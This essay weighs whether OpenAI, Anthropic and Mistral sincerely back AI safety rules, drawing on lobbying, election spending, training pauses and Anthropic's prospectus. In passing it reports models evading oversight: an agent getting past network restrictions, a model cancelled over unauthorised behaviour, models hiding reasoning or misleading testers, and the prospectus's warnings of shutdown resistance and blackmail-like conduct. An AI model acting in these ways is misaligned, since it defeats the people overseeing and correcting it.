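Companies rarely get exactly what they ask for, and several usually ask for the same thing. The table lists three requests about the AI Act and, separately, what followed, but it doesn't show that the requests caused the outcomes.

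| Date | Who asked | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI | Don't treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves | The Act gives these models separate duties |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy; Mistral argued for something similar | Replace binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct, without penalties at first | Binding duties, with fines starting a year later; a voluntary code; lighter rules for some open models |
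| July 2025 | More than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus | Delay the main duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems by two years | No delay for models; a delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems |

OpenAI's request became public in June 2023, when TIME published documents it had obtained from the Commission. A month earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate to license the most capable models. A company can believe both that future models need a licence and that GPT-3 doesn't. But OpenAI was inconsistent in asking for strict rules in public and lighter ones in a paper to officials. It did make some of its objections public. In May 2023, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat within days.

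Mistral was more open about what it wanted. In November 2023, Mensch argued publicly that the Act should regulate products rather than the underlying models. That would have moved much of the cost from Mistral to the companies that build on its models. Mistral also had an unusually good connection to the French government through Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in the EU, argued in *Trojan horses* (2024) that European start-ups had helped the large American companies weaken the law. It is unclear how much Mistral influenced the three governments, which had their own reasons to want a European AI industry.

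On 26 February 2024, 24 days after the EU governments approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would sell access to Mistral's models and invest €15 million. The same day, Mistral released its best model so far without publishing the weights. Some members of the European Parliament suspected they had made concessions to a European champion that was really a front for Microsoft. The size of the investment was weak evidence for that, since it was only about 4% of the €385 million Mistral had raised in December. But the deal weakened Mistral's claims to independence and openness, which had been its best arguments for lenient treatment.

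Mistral signed the 2025 letter, which asked for a delay to duties that would soon apply to it. The request is consistent with what Mensch says in public, but it doesn't meet the test of supporting rules that bind the company. Mistral's signature on the Code of Practice is some evidence of such support.

### State bills in the United States

California's SB 1047 was a harder test of AI companies' support for safety rules than the state laws that followed. The 2024 bill would have required developers of models that were very expensive to train to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, be able to shut them down and pay for outside audits. OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules belonged at the federal level and that the bill could drive companies out of California.

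Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a planned state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators did both. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53 required much less, and Anthropic backed it. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so most of the law's duties would have cost it little. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by joining the EU's Code or a federal testing agreement. The final law has a narrower provision that lets the state accept some federal incident reports in place of its own. Both companies supported New York's RAISE Act by the time Governor Hochul signed it, although Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticised an earlier version as too broad. Anthropic's support for Illinois's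 bill is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because that law will make the company pay for a yearly outside audit.

Amodei's demands have grown as Anthropic's position has improved. In 2024, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI commercially, it wanted a state agency removed from a bill. In 2026, as one of the two leaders, it wants a federal agency that can stop training. His explanation, that the danger has become clearer, is plausible after the summer's break-ins. But a company that wanted protection from competitors would also have changed its mind at about this time, so the change is weak evidence of motive.

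### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy in the midterm elections.

The group Leading the Future wants a single national approach to regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), it received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The newspaper adds that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, although OpenAI says the group is independent.

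Its rival, Public First, favours stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its associated non-profit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The restriction may have little effect, since a donation that pays for a group's other work can free up money for campaigns.

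The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (about 42%) for or against Alex Bores in one New York congressional race. Bores, who had written the RAISE Act as a state legislator, lost in June. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped fund the campaign against him, although OpenAI said it supported the law. Brockman is entitled to his own politics, but his spending makes OpenAI's stated support for it less credible.

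The race seems to have hurt the industry's reputation. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and one campaign-finance researcher told him the companies had underestimated how much people disliked AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and that it routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

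Totals for the industry's political spending depend on what one counts. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the election. Meta had separately announced $65 million for state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

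Anthropic's $40 million in donations supports rules that would bind it, but the sum is only about 0.12% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A company that wanted rules to hold back its competitors might well give the same amount.

### Pauses, delays and a cancelled release

OpenAI paused some of its work several times after the attack on Hugging Face. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training, which Kahn reported along with its tighter security controls. OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, after an agent got past network restrictions.

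These pauses delayed OpenAI while it was competing closely with Anthropic, but they are weak evidence of what its leaders believe about humanity's future. A chemical company would also stop production after a leak at its plant, if only because a second leak would bring lawsuits.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Days after Anthropic released a strong competitor, OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell in October. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers about the model's unauthorised behaviour. Commercial caution could explain part of it, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions. But OpenAI cancelled the model rather than releasing it and fixing it later, as companies often do with faulty software.

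Anthropic's first pause was similar. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had stopped outside hacking tests and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error.

The postponement Anthropic announced in November is different because no particular incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend it if safety work fell short, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

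A rough calculation shows what the delay might cost. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to about $17 billion. Suppose that the delay pushed all of the company's growth back by six of a quarter's 13 weeks. Revenue would then be lower than it would otherwise have been by

1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16%,

or about $2.7 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models. It would be higher if customers left for a competitor and didn't come back.

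Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, had described a hypothetical pause that cost Anthropic perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, or $84 billion over six weeks. In that scenario, though, the company had found serious danger in its own model, which would be much worse news than a precaution. The share price may also have risen for other reasons. Still, the founders got richer that day, so the sacrifice is weaker evidence of their sincerity than it would be if they had lost money.

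Even if Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in October, as Tech Trenches argues, the delay itself would cost the company the same.

Mistral hasn't announced a comparable pause, but Mensch thinks a slowdown is unnecessary, so this doesn't make him insincere. A fairer test is whether Mistral has given up money for the independence it recommends to others. It accepted American investors when it couldn't raise enough in Europe, and Microsoft's help in selling its models. Those decisions may have kept the company alive, but a customer who preferred a cheaper American model could defend that choice in the same way.

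### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

The strongest evidence against Anthropic is a change it made to its rules in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each one. Anthropic said at the time that the system implicitly required it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, some readers took statements like this to promise more than they did.

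Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced much of this with goals that are not "hard commitments". The company gave three reasons. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and even a long laboratory trial in biology gave ambiguous results. Governments had become less interested in safety. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

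Anthropic still promises, in an appendix to the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

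This condition will rarely hold. Amodei says that American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would usually be free to continue just when the race was closest. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its competitors are dangerous too, the policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, to approve the risk report.

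GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. That seems right about candour. But the change counts against Anthropic as evidence of motive, because the company dropped a promise before it had become expensive to keep. The change also helps explain why Amodei now wants a law, which would bind Anthropic and its competitors at the same time.

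Anthropic has also continued to release models, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. The company said its call for a slower pace concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. This fits the essay's concern about self-improvement, but Amodei also wrote, without that qualification, that companies must improve their models more slowly.

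### The share offering and the prospectus

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face and more than three months before the September essay. Amodei therefore called for a slowdown while his company was preparing to sell shares. Critics see this as advertising. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing".

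The market's first reaction doesn't fit that theory well. Dagens PS reports that AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's essay. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by late October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, though slower growth was probably the main reason.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic's public filing of 26 October devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail. It also says that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show.

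American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks of buying them, so Anthropic was not entirely free to leave these warnings out. If a prospectus omits something important, shareholders can sue, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's chief executive has written that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, so the company could hardly omit the subject. Long risk sections are also common, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warnings are therefore weak evidence for either side, because Anthropic would have had to include them whether its leaders were frightened or only cautious about lawsuits.

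In its draft IPO filing, Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic also tells investors that the returns on its safety work are unclear. In a sample week in July, it used about 6% of its research computing power for safety.

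In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the filing, so that it sounds like a normal company. He also finds that it presents recursive self-improvement as central to its business plan and does not intend to pace development alone. If he is right, Anthropic gives investors a calmer account than it gives lawmakers. That is inconsistent, but it also weakens the theory of fear marketing, because a company that used fear to sell its shares would presumably stress the danger most in the document offering them.

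The filing also helps test the cartel charge. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had about $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, most of which it owes no matter how fast it trains models. A slowdown would therefore slow its growth without reducing its bills much, although it could use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

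Anthropic warns investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and the loss of government contracts, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, which cites Politico. The warning is believable because Anthropic has already lost business with the Pentagon in a dispute over the military use of Claude. That loss is evidence that Anthropic will give up business for a principle, but not that it would slow down its research.

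Shareholders may make restraint harder. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that investors will ask hostile questions whenever a competitor releases a better model. But Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They can ignore investors' complaints, so those complaints would be a poor excuse for giving in.

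### What employees say in private

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September revealed some of what AI researchers tell one another. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that one colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying," and that another was glad Coxon had "taken the group chat public". Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar conversations, and some urged their executives to pause.

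In late November, Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden their reasoning or misled the people testing them. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and six days later Anthropic announced the delay.

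This is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear as marketing. Private warnings to colleagues don't advertise anything, and a researcher who resigns gives up a very well-paid job. Employees of several companies had also signed a petition in July asking the US government to support international work on pacing. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reports more than 1,100 signatures and lists Mistral among the signatories' employers. At least one person at Mistral evidently takes the danger more seriously than Mensch does, though it is unclear how many of its staff signed.

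But companies that talk about catastrophe attract people who already fear it, so agreement among their staff is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the staff who talk to reporters do so anonymously, and many presumably own shares. Above all, the employees' sincerity doesn't show that their employers are sincere. Some of the staff who spoke to Axios feared that their leaders would put profit before safety, which is close to what Mensch says.

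Restrictions on what employees may say can also be read in two ways. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had removed the provision. Thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies then published a letter asking for the right to warn the public, as Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports.

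Alarm about AI in general and criticism of one company affect sales differently. OpenAI could benefit from the belief that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, and still be hurt by a former employee who described its careless practices. A company that profited from fear could therefore still have reason to silence frightened employees, which weakens the restrictions as evidence against the marketing theory. The negligence charge rests on the distinction between general alarm and criticism of one company, and the old agreements fit that charge rather well.

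In its current policy, Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic is not known to have tried to stop Coxon from saying what he did about the company.
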